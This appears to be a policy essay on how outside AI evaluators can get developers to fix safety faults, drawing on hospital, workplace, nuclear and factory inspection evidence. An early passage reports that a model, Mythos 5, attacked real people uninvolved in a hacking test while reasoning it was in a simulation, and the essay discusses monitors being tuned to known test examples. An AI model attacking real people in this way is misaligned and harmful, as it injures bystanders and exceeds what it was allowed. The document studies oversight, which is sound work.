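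Findings fail to persuade a developer when the repair is expensive or when staff can explain them away. During one of the institute's hacking tests in July 2026, Mythos 5 attacked real people who had nothing to do with the test. A developer could reply that the model thought it was in a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran versions of the test in a simulated setting to see how far that belief could excuse the attacks. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its grounds were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model suspects a simulation.

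Outside findings can also settle arguments between staff. Suppose an engineer has spent six months asking for a better monitor, and a product manager has answered that it would delay a launch by three weeks. An evaluator's report gives the engineer a number she did not produce, which makes it harder for the manager to dismiss the problem as her opinion. This works only if she hears about the finding and both of them answer to someone who will decide. The dismissals at OpenAI could make staff elsewhere reluctant to press for safety measures as she did. The evaluator also risks being seen as the safety team's ally, in which case managers will discount its next report as that team's view.

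If a developer has promised to hold back any model above a danger threshold and an evaluator finds that a model exceeds it, managers who want to launch must defend breaking the promise as well as the launch. In California, they may have to defend the breach to the attorney general. The promise has to match something evaluators can measure. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, for example, fell on both sides of 40 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating. A company that had promised extra safeguards for any model above 40 hours could have chosen an estimate below that line and avoided adding them. It could also loosen the promise before its next model.

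### Persuading people outside it

An evaluator can put pressure on a developer to fix a fault by publishing it, because customers, reporters and prospective employees can then see it. For this to work, the evaluator needs the right to publish, and readers need to be able to tell a serious finding from a routine one. Leicht thinks readers are losing this ability because companies keep releasing models with worrying test results, nothing happens, and people get used to it. He imagines sceptics dismissing a future warning because evaluators had also worried about OpenAI's o1, which did no great damage. Alarming results can even help a developer, since evidence that a model is dangerously good at hacking is also evidence that it is capable.

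Leicht would like test results to lead to an explicit recommendation, from the evaluator or another body, ranging from "don't release this at all" to release without limits. The recommendation should also state whether the concern is about the current model or where development is heading. Evaluators who did this would sometimes be visibly wrong, but people could then track their accuracy and would have a better reason to listen to them than they have now. The effect of publicity alone is easier to measure in hospitals and workplaces, where it has a longer history.

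Customers, insurers and investors can apply pressure with money. A bank that wants to use a developer's AI agents may ask whether any outsider has tested the system that monitors them, and an insurer may charge more if nobody has. This works only if they can take their business elsewhere and the fault threatens them in particular, so the pressure is weakest for the largest dangers. A bank will worry that an agent might leak its customers' data, but it loses little if the same model helps a stranger make a weapon. If an insurance policy pays out at most $500 million, the premium will reflect that sum even if an accident could do $10 billion of damage. Buyers are also tempted to stay with a supplier that fails an inspection unless they have signed a contract that obliges them to leave, as some clothing brands have.

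An evaluator can also take its findings to someone with power over the developer, if its contract allows this and that person is willing to act. In November 2026 the UK institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI capabilities could come to advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though this was highly uncertain. Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November and quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee two days later, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and called for an international agreement under which independent experts could check how developers manage risk, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. But British testing is voluntary, so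 Burnham could only ask the companies to be open and offer them the institute's help.

An evaluator's reports to a government can reduce harm even if the developer changes nothing. A day after Burnham's appearance, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the institute's hardest simulated company network in one run that took just over five hours. OpenAI had released the model two weeks earlier, with stricter safeguards than the version the institute tested. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their defences immediately, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. But a developer who expects an evaluator's notes to reach a regulator or a court has a reason to show the evaluator less.

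An evaluator that refuses to take part denies the developer the use of its name. This works if the developer wants that name, people notice its absence and nobody equally credible steps in. If Apollo Research alone had turned down OpenAI's terms in November, OpenAI would still have had three partners to announce. If all four had refused, OpenAI would have visibly failed to meet Altman's September pledge. An evaluator that refuses also loses its access to the models, so the public ends up knowing less. SecureBio takes part and then states publicly when it had too little access to judge a risk, which gets part of the benefit of refusing with less loss of access and public knowledge.

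### Four chances multiplied together

Whichever route an evaluator uses, four things must happen before its work makes a practice safer. Someone has to find the problem, the finding has to reach a person who can decide, that person has to act on it, and the repair has to work. If each chance assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, then

chance of a safer practice = found × reaches a decision-maker × acted on × fixed properly.

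The numbers below are invented for a case in which the facilitator reports once and leaves, while the evaluator with an improvement mandate stays longer, gets a written answer from a named manager and returns to test the fix. For each link, the table also gives the overall result if that link alone became certain.

| Link | Facilitating mandate | Overall, if this link were certain | Improvement mandate | Overall, if this link were certain |
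|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found | 60% | 10.5% | 70% | 36% |
| Reaches a decision-maker | 70% | 9% | 90% | 28% |
| Acted on | 30% | 21% | 50% | 50.4% |
| Fixed properly | 50% | 12.6% | 80% | 31.5% |
| **All four** | **6.3%** | | **25.2%** | |

Of 100 such faults, the facilitator's work leads to about 6 working repairs and the improver's to about 25. Each of the improver's advantages looks modest alone, but their effects multiply. Under both mandates the weakest link is the decision to act, and strengthening it would help most. I assumed this link is the weakest because it is the one the evaluator has the least control over. An evaluator can get better at finding faults and can retest repairs, but it can't make a manager pay for them.

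The result depends heavily on the assumption that a developer becomes more willing to act when an evaluator stays and asks for written answers. If the chance of action stayed at 30%, the improvement mandate would produce about 15 repairs, not 25. A facilitator could match that without giving any advice if the developer had made a firm promise in advance that raised the chance of action to 70%. The main obstacle would be different at another company. Suppose managers act on 90% of what they hear and 80% of their repairs work, but evaluators get four days and find only 20% of the faults. If 90% of findings reach the managers, 13 faults in 100 get fixed. If managers acted on everything they heard, one or two more would be fixed, while finding every fault would raise the total to 65. Willing companies should therefore offer evaluators time and access first, while reluctant ones need something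 that forces a decision.

The company would have made some of these repairs anyway. If its own staff would have found and fixed 10 of the improver's 25 faults, the evaluator's contribution is the other 15.

### Claude Mythos 5.1 and the loss of access

A developer can prevent an evaluator from influencing it by withholding a model. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1, meant for work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, is available only through trusted access programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). The Financial Times reported that the UK institute did not get Mythos 5.1 before release, although comparable American organisations did. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release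 testing, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

Anthropic gave no public reason. Its announcement said that the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that the company was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. A fuller explanation came later that month, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official told Politico that this was because "they're American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The administration wanted American systems to be secure before partners received the models.

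LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the Mythos 5.1 decision to that request. This is the likeliest explanation, but it doesn't fit all the facts. Ticong points out that the institute was allowed to test Mythos 5, which had also gone only to selected American organisations. The institute also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, within days of missing out on Mythos 5.1. A policy covering every new model should have stopped both tests. Anthropic's pause on some outside cyber evaluations after the July incident may also have played a part, though Anthropic has not given it as a reason.

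The institute lost the period in which its findings could most easily have changed the safeguards. It could still test Fable 5.1 as an ordinary customer, but it could not test the version with looser restrictions. Testing after release preserves the first link of the chain but weakens the third, because customers already rely on the model and changes annoy them. If that halved the facilitator's 30% chance of action, its repairs would fall from 6 in 100 to 3.

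Anthropic faced few consequences for skipping the UK pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1. The Cabinet Office did not criticise the company and said that the institute still worked closely with it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes Miles Brundage calling the episode a "worrying precedent" and notes his view that the institute has more capacity than its American counterpart. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that on 9 September, as the story spread, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to a different outside group, which had reviewed security incidents at OpenAI. A developer that can choose among evaluators can drop one and still truthfully say that outsiders test its models.

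The UK regained its access by lobbying another government. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, and The Straits Times carried the story as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). LBC credits the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, with persuading the administration. A nonprofit evaluator would have had no minister to lobby for it. By November the institute was again testing an OpenAI model before release.

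Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute that relies on developers to volunteer "has no teeth", and wants governments to make independent testing mandatory. Narayan has defended the voluntary system without ruling out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. A British law would have helped if Anthropic had merely preferred not to be tested. It would have helped much less here, because Anthropic would have faced a legal duty in Britain and a contrary request from its own government. The company could have avoided that conflict by not selling the model there.

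### Who has to prove what

Some critics think that evaluators do harm even when their tests are good. In *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations*, an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI points out that leading experts have warned of human extinction from AI but disagree about how likely it is and how to prevent it. The adviser argues that when experts reasonably disagree about whether a research programme could kill everyone, the companies should have to prove that it won't. Evaluators admit that they cannot show a model to be safe, yet under evaluation, the adviser argues, companies keep developing and releasing models unless an outsider shows that a particular one is dangerous.

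The adviser adds that evaluators make this arrangement look respectable, because outsiders assume that someone is checking and read the evaluators' silence about extinction as a sign that things are under control. The adviser also objects that donors pay for testing that companies get free and find useful, with money that could have gone into campaigning for binding rules. The adviser quotes Barnes, METR's chief executive, who said that METR did its early work under non-disclosure agreements and "didn't have formal authorisation to alert anyone".

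Anthropic assured Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the behaviour seen in three security incidents. Casar replied that nobody outside the company could evaluate that claim while Anthropic withheld the logs. When outsiders have to prove a danger and the developer holds the evidence, they can fail even if they are right.

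Readers who replied to the essay made some good points. One argued that evaluators did not put the burden of proof on the public. Companies may sell a product unless a law restricts it, so everyone else has to persuade legislators to act. American drug companies could sell what they liked until a series of laws, the strongest passed in 1962 after a drug disaster, made them prove their case first. Other readers argued that a law is easier to pass when the people and methods needed to enforce it already exist. The essay's claim that no regulation demands outside audits is now out of date, since the EU's Code of Practice expects them, with exceptions. Its complaint that almost no law requires a company to act on the results holds up better.

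These replies answer the charge that evaluators shifted the burden of proof better than the charge that they lend legitimacy. Closing METR would not make any developer prove its models safe, but a developer can still use METR's name to reassure people, whatever METR wrote. Evaluators can partly address this by how they frame their work. They can ask the developer to write the argument that a model is safe and then attack it, so that any gap counts against the company. METR did this when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report, although Anthropic did not need METR's agreement to keep using its models. Evaluators can also report a lack of evidence as a finding, as the UK institute did when it told Burnham that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

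### False reassurance and familiar tests

A clean test result can do harm if it makes people less careful. Suppose that 20 of every 100 models are dangerous and that a short test catches 40% of the dangerous ones. The company holds back those 8 and releases the other 92, of which 12 are dangerous. A clean result has therefore lowered the chance that a model is dangerous only from 20% to 13%.

Suppose 20 of every 100 models are dangerous and an outside test catches 8 of them before they cause harm. Without the test, a company might be nervous enough to take extra precautions, such as a slow release to a few customers. If these prevent harm in half the dangerous cases, 10 models cause harm. If the company uses the test but drops the precautions whenever a model passes, the 12 dangerous models that the test missed cause harm, which is worse than having no test. If it keeps the precautions, the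 number falls to 6. A weak test is therefore worth having only if the company doesn't treat it as a substitute for caution, and a published report should state what share of real dangers the test would probably have missed.

A company that treats an assessment as box-ticking wants it to exist but doesn't much care what is in it. Agreements encourage this when they call for an outside evaluator but let the companies set the standard, as the White House accord does.

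Developers can also learn to pass a test without being dishonest. If an evaluator gives the company with the weak monitor all 200 of its examples, 80 of which the monitor missed, engineers will naturally work on those 80. A year later the monitor might flag 190 of the same 200, raising its score from 60% to 95%. On 200 new examples it might flag only 130, or 65%, because most of the improvement came from familiarity with the test.

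If the evaluator keeps every example secret, the company can't tune its monitor to them, but its engineers have nothing to learn from. The evaluator can instead share half the examples and hold back the rest. If the monitor later flags 95 of the 100 examples the company has seen and 65 of the 100 it hasn't, the evaluator can report the second figure as the monitor's real performance and the 30-point gap as a measure of how far the company has tuned the monitor to the examples it saw.

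## Whether accreditation and inspection improve safety in other industries

Engineers who tune a monitor to an evaluator's examples can raise its score without making it catch much more harm. Similarly, hospitals can improve their compliance with accreditation standards without improving care much. To find out whether they do, a few researchers have measured care separately from compliance.

### Hospitals that met the standards

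In 1998 the South African province of KwaZulu-Natal hired an accreditation body, COHSASA, to work with its public hospitals. Researchers chose 20 hospitals at random, and ten of them started the programme about two years before the other ten. Under its broad mandate, COHSASA helped each hospital score itself against some 6,000 criteria and then improve, before a separate team judged the result.

*The Impact of Accreditation on the Quality of Hospital Care* (Salmon, Heavens and colleagues, 2003) compared hospitals that went through accreditation first with hospitals still waiting for it. The first group raised its average accreditation score from 48% to 78%, while the waiting group stayed at 43%. The researchers also sent their own assistants to measure eight things that accreditation ought to affect, such as the completeness of medical records, the labelling of drugs and the supply of soap.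 Only nurses' opinion of their hospital clearly improved relative to the waiting group, by about six points out of 100. Drug labelling gained twelve points, but with so few hospitals that could be chance. Sanitation and surgical notes improved slightly more in the waiting hospitals.

The trial may have missed real gains. The assistants first visited the accreditation group about ten months after COHSASA did, when those hospitals could already have made the easy repairs. Their second visit came only eight months later. By the end only one hospital had full accreditation. The researchers had to drop newborn deaths as a measure because the hospitals recorded them so inconsistently. COHSASA's chief executive co-wrote a commentary that blamed faulty measurement for the disappointing result.

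A larger trial in Tanzania had better measurements and reached much the same result. It covered 237 private and church-run clinics and hospitals, all of which were assessed under a programme called SafeCare. Half also received an improvement plan, mentoring, training and access to loans. At least 18 months later, the supported group scored 4.4 points higher on SafeCare's standards, according to *Effect of a multifaceted intervention to improve clinical quality of care* (King, Powell-Jackson and colleagues, 2021). Observers who watched staff treat patients found that they took the right precautions against infection 57% of the time in the supported group, compared with 55% in the other. Healthy fieldworkers also visited the clinics pretending to be ill. The supported clinics treated 27% of them correctly and the others 29%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

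Both programmes worked mainly by helping clinics improve, and neither could do much to a clinic that ignored its advice. In Kenya, by contrast, government inspectors visited clinics and hospitals in randomly chosen local markets and could issue warnings or recommend closure, but offered no money or mentoring. Bedoya, Das and Dolinger (2022), in *Randomized Regulation*, followed all 1,348 facilities in three counties. Their own team scored the facilities three to eight months after the inspections ended, and the inspected ones scored 0.49 standard deviations higher. Among licensed private and nonprofit facilities the gain was 8.8 percentage points, twice what SafeCare achieved on a different checklist, and SafeCare cost at least 26 times as much per facility. In some markets the inspectors also displayed a grade from A to D, which made no further difference.

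The Kenyan study has no data on patients' health, and the Tanzanian one is a warning that a checklist score can rise without better treatment. But the Kenyan gains were largest in buildings, equipment and supplies, which a clinic can't acquire by improving its paperwork.

### Hospital deaths

American hospitals must pass an outside inspection to be paid by Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. About three-quarters pay a private accreditor, usually the Joint Commission, and the rest are inspected by their state. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared the two groups using 4.2 million admissions to 4,400 hospitals.

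Among patients with one of 15 common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at state-inspected ones. For six kinds of surgery, the death rate was 2.4% at both. Accredited hospitals readmitted slightly fewer medical patients (22.4% against 23.2%), and patients rated them slightly lower, at 3.2 stars against 3.4.

Lam and colleagues' conclusion that hospital accreditation is not associated with lower mortality is too strong. Mortality among medical patients was 0.4 percentage points lower with accreditation (confidence interval 0.1 to 0.8). This difference was not significant under the strict threshold they had set to allow for several comparisons. If accreditation caused the difference, it would prevent four deaths in every 1,000 medical admissions.

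Accreditation may well not have caused the difference. Hospitals choose whether to be accredited, and those that do are larger and more urban. Of the state-inspected hospitals, 93% had fewer than 100 beds. The researchers adjusted for size, location and patients' illnesses, and expected any remaining difference in resources to make accreditation look better. More importantly, the study compares two kinds of inspection, so it can't show what would happen to hospitals that nobody inspected. Hospitals in both groups had Medicare payments at stake, and PSNet's *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, a note on the study, suggests that state and private inspections may have become more alike.

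Pellegrini (2019), a surgeon, objected that 79% of 170 published articles on accreditation or certification had favourable findings and only 2% had negative ones. But self-selection can bias many studies in the same direction. Many studies also measure whether hospitals follow procedures that the accreditor itself promotes. A systematic review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, found 24 studies of patient outcomes, of which 15 reported a benefit and five did not. Results from individual countries also conflict. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* found that deaths from heart attack and stroke fell in South Korean hospitals after accreditation, but it had no unaccredited hospitals for comparison, so deaths may have been falling anyway. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve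 the quality of healthcare*, which did have a comparison group, found no significant improvement and a possible rise in deaths.

The Joint Commission inspects hospitals unannounced, which allows a cleaner test because patients admitted in the week of a visit are much like those admitted just before or after it. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys*, compared these weeks at 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, the 30-day death rate was 0.12 percentage points lower for people admitted during inspections, from a base of about 7.2%, or about 290 fewer deaths among 245,000 patients. In major teaching hospitals the difference was 0.38 points.

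The effect was small, but it was larger than the effect in 99.5% of 1,000 random shuffles of the inspection dates. The researchers found no change in infections, length of stay or the other complications they tracked, so they can't say what the staff did differently. The hospitals were evidently capable of slightly safer care than they normally gave, but the improvement ended when the inspectors left, and a visit every 18 to 36 months did not make it permanent. An evaluator who spends a few days with an AI developer might likewise see better monitoring than the developer normally does.

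The best evidence on healthcare inspection is thin. A Cochrane review, *External inspection of compliance with standards for improved healthcare outcomes* (Flodgren, Gonçalves-Bradley and Pomey, 2016), searched for controlled studies up to June 2015 and included two. One was the KwaZulu-Natal trial. The other followed English hospitals before and after a programme of infection inspections, and found that cases of MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics, were already falling before the programme and did not fall faster afterwards. The reviewers rated the certainty of both studies' findings as very low.

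### Workplace inspections

Evidence on workplace safety is better, partly because injuries are common enough to count and partly because governments have sometimes chosen whom to inspect by lottery. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared each of 409 randomly inspected Californian firms in dangerous industries with a similar firm that had not been inspected. According to the Department of Labor's review of the study, injuries fell by 9.5% after an inspection and their cost fell by 26%. The inspected firms did not lose sales or jobs, or close more often. The department rated the evidence as moderate because the researchers did not know which firms had been in the lottery but were not picked, so they had to build their own comparison group.

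Between 2001 and 2010 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used a lottery to choose which workplaces to inspect among those with two to four times the average injury rate. It kept records of the draw, so researchers could compare the chosen workplaces with the rest. According to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, the sample included 13,251 workplaces, and being chosen reduced serious injuries by 3% over the year of the inspection and the next three. About a fifth of the chosen workplaces were never inspected. For those that were, the reduction was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per workplace. The result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07).

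The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reports a larger effect, with each inspection preventing 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%. The longer period explains some of the difference. Some of the rest probably comes from how the estimates treat workplaces that lost the lottery but were inspected later, as 24% were within three years. Counting them as uninspected understates the effect of inspection. At $3,400 per inspection, OSHA spent roughly $1,400 for each serious injury prevented on the higher estimate and $4,250 on the lower one. Johnson and colleagues calculate that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where inspectors were likely to do the most good.

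The evidence before this trial was less consistent. Cochrane's *Inspections to prevent occupational diseases and injuries*, which covered 23 studies up to January 2013, found that inspections reduced injuries in the long term but probably not in the short term, and rated the evidence as low or very low quality. Workers interviewed for some of the studies doubted that inspections did much, because they were rare and employers could fix a hazard just for the visit.

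The Institute for Work & Health, a Canadian research centre, reviewed studies from 1990 to 2013 and found strong evidence that workplace inspections reduce injuries when they lead to citations and fines. The evidence on inspections without penalties is weaker and suggests they have no effect.

### Publishing violations

OSHA's fines also gave researchers a way to measure the effect of publicity. In 2009 the agency began sending press releases to local newspapers and trade magazines about employers whose penalties reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. Employers fined just above and just below the cutoff had usually committed about equally serious violations, but those above it were much more likely to appear in the news. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compared what other employers did after fines on either side of the cutoff.

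*Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of Johnson's paper, reports that after an OSHA press release, workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations. A typical inspection leads to 48% fewer violations at the inspected workplace. Injuries also fell after press releases. Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to achieve the effect of one press release. In a later talk, Johnson (2022) showed that there was a weaker effect on employers up to 50 kilometres away, and that the effect was larger where local newspapers were healthy.

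The estimate comes from fines near one threshold, so it may not hold for publicity about minor faults or disasters. The publicity also came from an agency that could inspect and fine neighbouring employers next. Employers improved where unions were strong but not where unions were weak. Johnson's explanation is that employers feared what their workers would do with the information. That may be why the grades in Kenyan clinics had no added effect, since a patient who reads a bad grade can go elsewhere but can't bargain.

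AI developers have few unions, but they compete for researchers who can easily leave, so publicity might influence developers most through their staff. Publicity about one developer could also lead its rivals to check their own monitoring.

### Management standards

Many companies buy a certificate to show customers that they are well run. The best known are based on standards from the International Organization for Standardization, such as ISO 9001 on quality and ISO 14001 on environmental management. A company writes down its procedures, checks that staff follow them and corrects what goes wrong. A private certifier, which the company chooses and pays, then visits to confirm that the system exists and works. More than a million organisations hold ISO 9001 certificates. ISO 14001 requires a company to set environmental goals and commit to obeying the law, but it sets no limit on pollution.

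The effect of certification is hard to measure because good companies may be more likely to seek it. In a 2010 paper on ISO 9001, Levine and Toffel studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching certified companies with similar uncertified ones. Certified companies went out of business far less often, and their sales, jobs and wages grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Random safety inspections in the same state had cut that cost by about a quarter. A small effect on injuries is to be expected, since ISO 9001 is not a safety standard, and some of the better results may only reflect which companies apply for certificates.

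A 2006 study by Toffel of thousands of American factories found that those with better environmental records were more likely to adopt the ISO 14001 standard. The adopters also went on to reduce their pollution more than the similar factories Toffel matched them with. Matching can account only for differences that appear in the data, though, and a newly determined manager might both seek a certificate and cut pollution.

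Terlaak and King (2006) followed American factories over 11 years and found that they grew faster after ISO 9000 certification, but that better operations did not explain the growth. The growth was larger where buyers had more trouble judging suppliers. A certificate can therefore be worth its cost to a company because it reassures customers, whether or not the company changes anything. ISO published a similar management standard for AI, ISO 42001, in 2023, and Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. Certification to that standard shows that a company has a system for managing AI risks, but not that its models meet any particular level of safety.

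An outside check still seems better than none. King and Lenox reported in 2000 that members of Responsible Care, a code of conduct the American chemical industry adopted after the Bhopal disaster, were cutting their pollution more slowly than chemical companies that had not joined. At the time they studied it, the code had neither outside certification nor penalties.

### The nuclear industry's institute

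After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta before the end of the year. The companies fund it, and every operator of a commercial reactor joined. Its role is a clear example of a mandate to improve practice.

About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other companies spends roughly two weeks at each plant. They watch operators in the control room, follow maintenance crews and ask managers why they work as they do. They compare the plant with the best practice they know, which is usually well above the legal minimum. The team then lists what should improve, discusses it with the company's chief executive and grades the plant from 1 to 5. INPO also sends people to help with weak areas, and the next team checks whether the company has dealt with the previous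 team's findings.

INPO cannot fine anyone or close a plant, but companies face pressure from their peers, their insurer and their regulator. The chief executives see one another's grades at an annual meeting, where the head of a poor performer must face colleagues who have reason to be angry. As Joseph Rees explained in *Hostages of Each Other*, his 1994 book on INPO, another serious accident anywhere could finish the whole industry. The companies' mutual insurer requires INPO membership and takes the grades into account when setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut a reactor, inspects the same plants.

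Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO's peer pressure depended on the regulator. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years, and the company had done little about it. In March 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Only then, after INPO told the company that its top management was at fault and other chief executives joined in, did the company's leaders leave.

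INPO does not publish its grades or reports, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the commission withhold the reports from a consumer group that had asked for them. This secrecy helps operators speak frankly to visitors from rival plants. But people who live near a reactor can't learn its grade, and outsiders can't test whether good grades predict safe operation.

The industry's record improved greatly. In 1980 a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns per year of operation, and by the 2000s it had fewer than one. But INPO took in every plant at once, so there is no comparison group. Over the same period the commission tightened its rules and the companies gained experience. The companies also had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns, because a reactor that keeps running earns more. The system has also missed serious faults. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse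 plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving a thin layer of steel to hold in the pressure. Neither INPO nor the commission had caught it.

AI developers could copy the peer reviews more easily than the conditions around them. Utilities in the 1980s mostly had regional monopolies, so they lost little by showing a neighbour how they ran a reactor. Leading AI developers sell to the same customers and guard their methods from each other. They have no mutual insurer that reads their grades, and no regulator that routinely inspects them. They may share the utilities' fear that one company's accident would bring severe rules for all of them, and that similarity would be the strongest reason to imitate INPO.

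### The Bangladesh accord

Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building in Bangladesh that housed several clothing factories, collapsed on 24 April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people. Private auditors had visited two of the factories for a European buyers' scheme to check working conditions, but their mandate did not cover the building's structural safety.

Within weeks of the 2013 Rana Plaza factory collapse in Bangladesh, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety. Before then, a brand could read a bad audit report and keep ordering from the factory. The accord was a contract that bound brands to act on what inspectors found, and unions could take them to arbitration if they did not. More than 200 brands eventually signed, covering about 1,600 factories.

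The accord also changed who controlled the inspectors. Each brand paid into a common fund in proportion to its orders, up to $500,000 a year, and a chief inspector independent of the brands and the factories ran the programme. Engineers checked each building's structure, wiring and fire protection, and the accord published their reports with a dated plan for repairs. The engineers later returned to see whether the factory had done the work. Brands had to make sure suppliers could afford the repairs, and had to stop buying from any factory that refused to make them.

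The first round of inspections covered about 1,100 factories and found more than 80,000 hazards. Some buildings were so weak that the inspectors had them evacuated at once. By 2018 factories had repaired about 85% of the hazards, and brands had stopped doing business with around a hundred factories that would not cooperate. Two unions took brands to arbitration for failing to get repairs done, and both cases ended in settlements, one for more than $2 million.

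The repairs made under the Bangladesh factory safety accord are better evidence than a rising audit score, since an engineer can see whether a factory has a fire door. But the accord's own engineers counted the repairs, and nobody knows how many would have happened anyway after the Rana Plaza collapse, since the government and a separate group of mostly North American brands were also inspecting factories. No collapse on that scale has followed, but such disasters are too rare for a few years without one to prove much. In July 2017 a boiler explosion killed 13 people at Multifabs, a factory under the accord. The accord's inspections did not cover boilers at the time but later began to include them.

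Laura Boudreau, an economist, persuaded members of the North American group to enforce a Bangladeshi law on worker safety committees at a random selection of 84 supplier factories. Her 2024 paper reports that the factories where they enforced it complied more and became slightly safer without losing efficiency. Most of the gains came from factories that were already better managed.

### What stood behind each regime

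The table sorts the regimes by the inspector's role and by what a company risked if it ignored the findings. The last column rates how strongly the evidence links the result to the regime.

| Regime | Role | Cost of ignoring the findings | Result | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KwaZulu-Natal accreditation | Improvement | No certificate | Standards score up 30 points; care almost unchanged | Low: small trial, poor timing |
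| SafeCare, Tanzania | Improvement | A lower level | Standards score up 4.4 points; care unchanged | High |
| Kenyan inspections | Verification | Warning or closure | Checklist score up 0.49 standard deviations; health unknown | High for the checklist |
| American hospital accreditation | Verification, some advice | Medicare payments, in principle | Little difference from state inspection | Low: hospitals choose |
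| Joint Commission visits | Verification | The same | Deaths down 0.12 points, that week only | Fairly high |
| OSHA inspections | Verification | Fines | Serious injuries down 4% to 9% | Fairly high |
| OSHA press releases | Verification, with publicity | Pressure from workers | Violations nearby down 73% | Fairly high, near one threshold |
| ISO certificates | Verification of procedures | Lost customers | Small gains in injuries and pollution | Low: companies choose |
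| INPO | Improvement | Peers, insurer, regulator | Unplanned shutdowns down by more than 85% | Low: no comparison group |
| Bangladesh accord | Verification and follow-up | Lost orders | About 85% of hazards repaired | Moderate: no comparison group |

Regimes in which someone could penalise inaction mostly have better results than those that offered only advice or a certificate. Helping organisations improve does not explain success by itself, because the two healthcare programmes that offered the most help did not change how patients were treated. American hospital accreditation looks like an exception, since accredited hospitals risk losing Medicare payments. However, the state-inspected hospitals that Lam and colleagues compared them with faced the same threat, so the comparison cannot show its effect. The threat may also be remote. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2017 that the Joint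 Commission had kept accrediting hospitals after inspectors found serious problems.

Most of this pattern rests on comparing hospitals in one country with factories in another, using different measures of success. The only direct support comes from workplace studies, where inspections with fines did better than those without, and publicity worked only near strong unions. With only ten regimes, another feature could explain the results equally well. The regimes that did best dealt with hazards that inspectors could see, such as an unguarded machine or a missing fire door, and repairing these directly reduced the danger. Those that did worst checked whether an organisation had the right procedures, and relied on the procedures to change how staff such as nurses worked.

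These two explanations lead to different advice for AI. If consequences matter most, an evaluator's findings need to be backed by a regulator, a contract or an insurer. If the check's closeness to the harm matters most, evaluators should spend less time on whether a developer has a monitoring policy and more on sending harmful sessions through the monitor and counting how many it catches. The accord did both, so its results can't show which matters more. None of these studies compares penalties plus expert help with penalties alone, so they can't show whether evaluators should also advise on repairs.

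## What developers changed after outside assessments

No regulator has assigned AI evaluators at random, so the evidence that they change what developers do comes from individual cases. In each, the developer acted on an evaluator's findings or declined to, and at least one of the two described this publicly. Developers have fixed specific faults quickly, sometimes within a day, and have rewritten arguments that evaluators criticised. None of the best-documented cases clearly shows an evaluator stopping or delaying a release.

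### Repairs to safeguards

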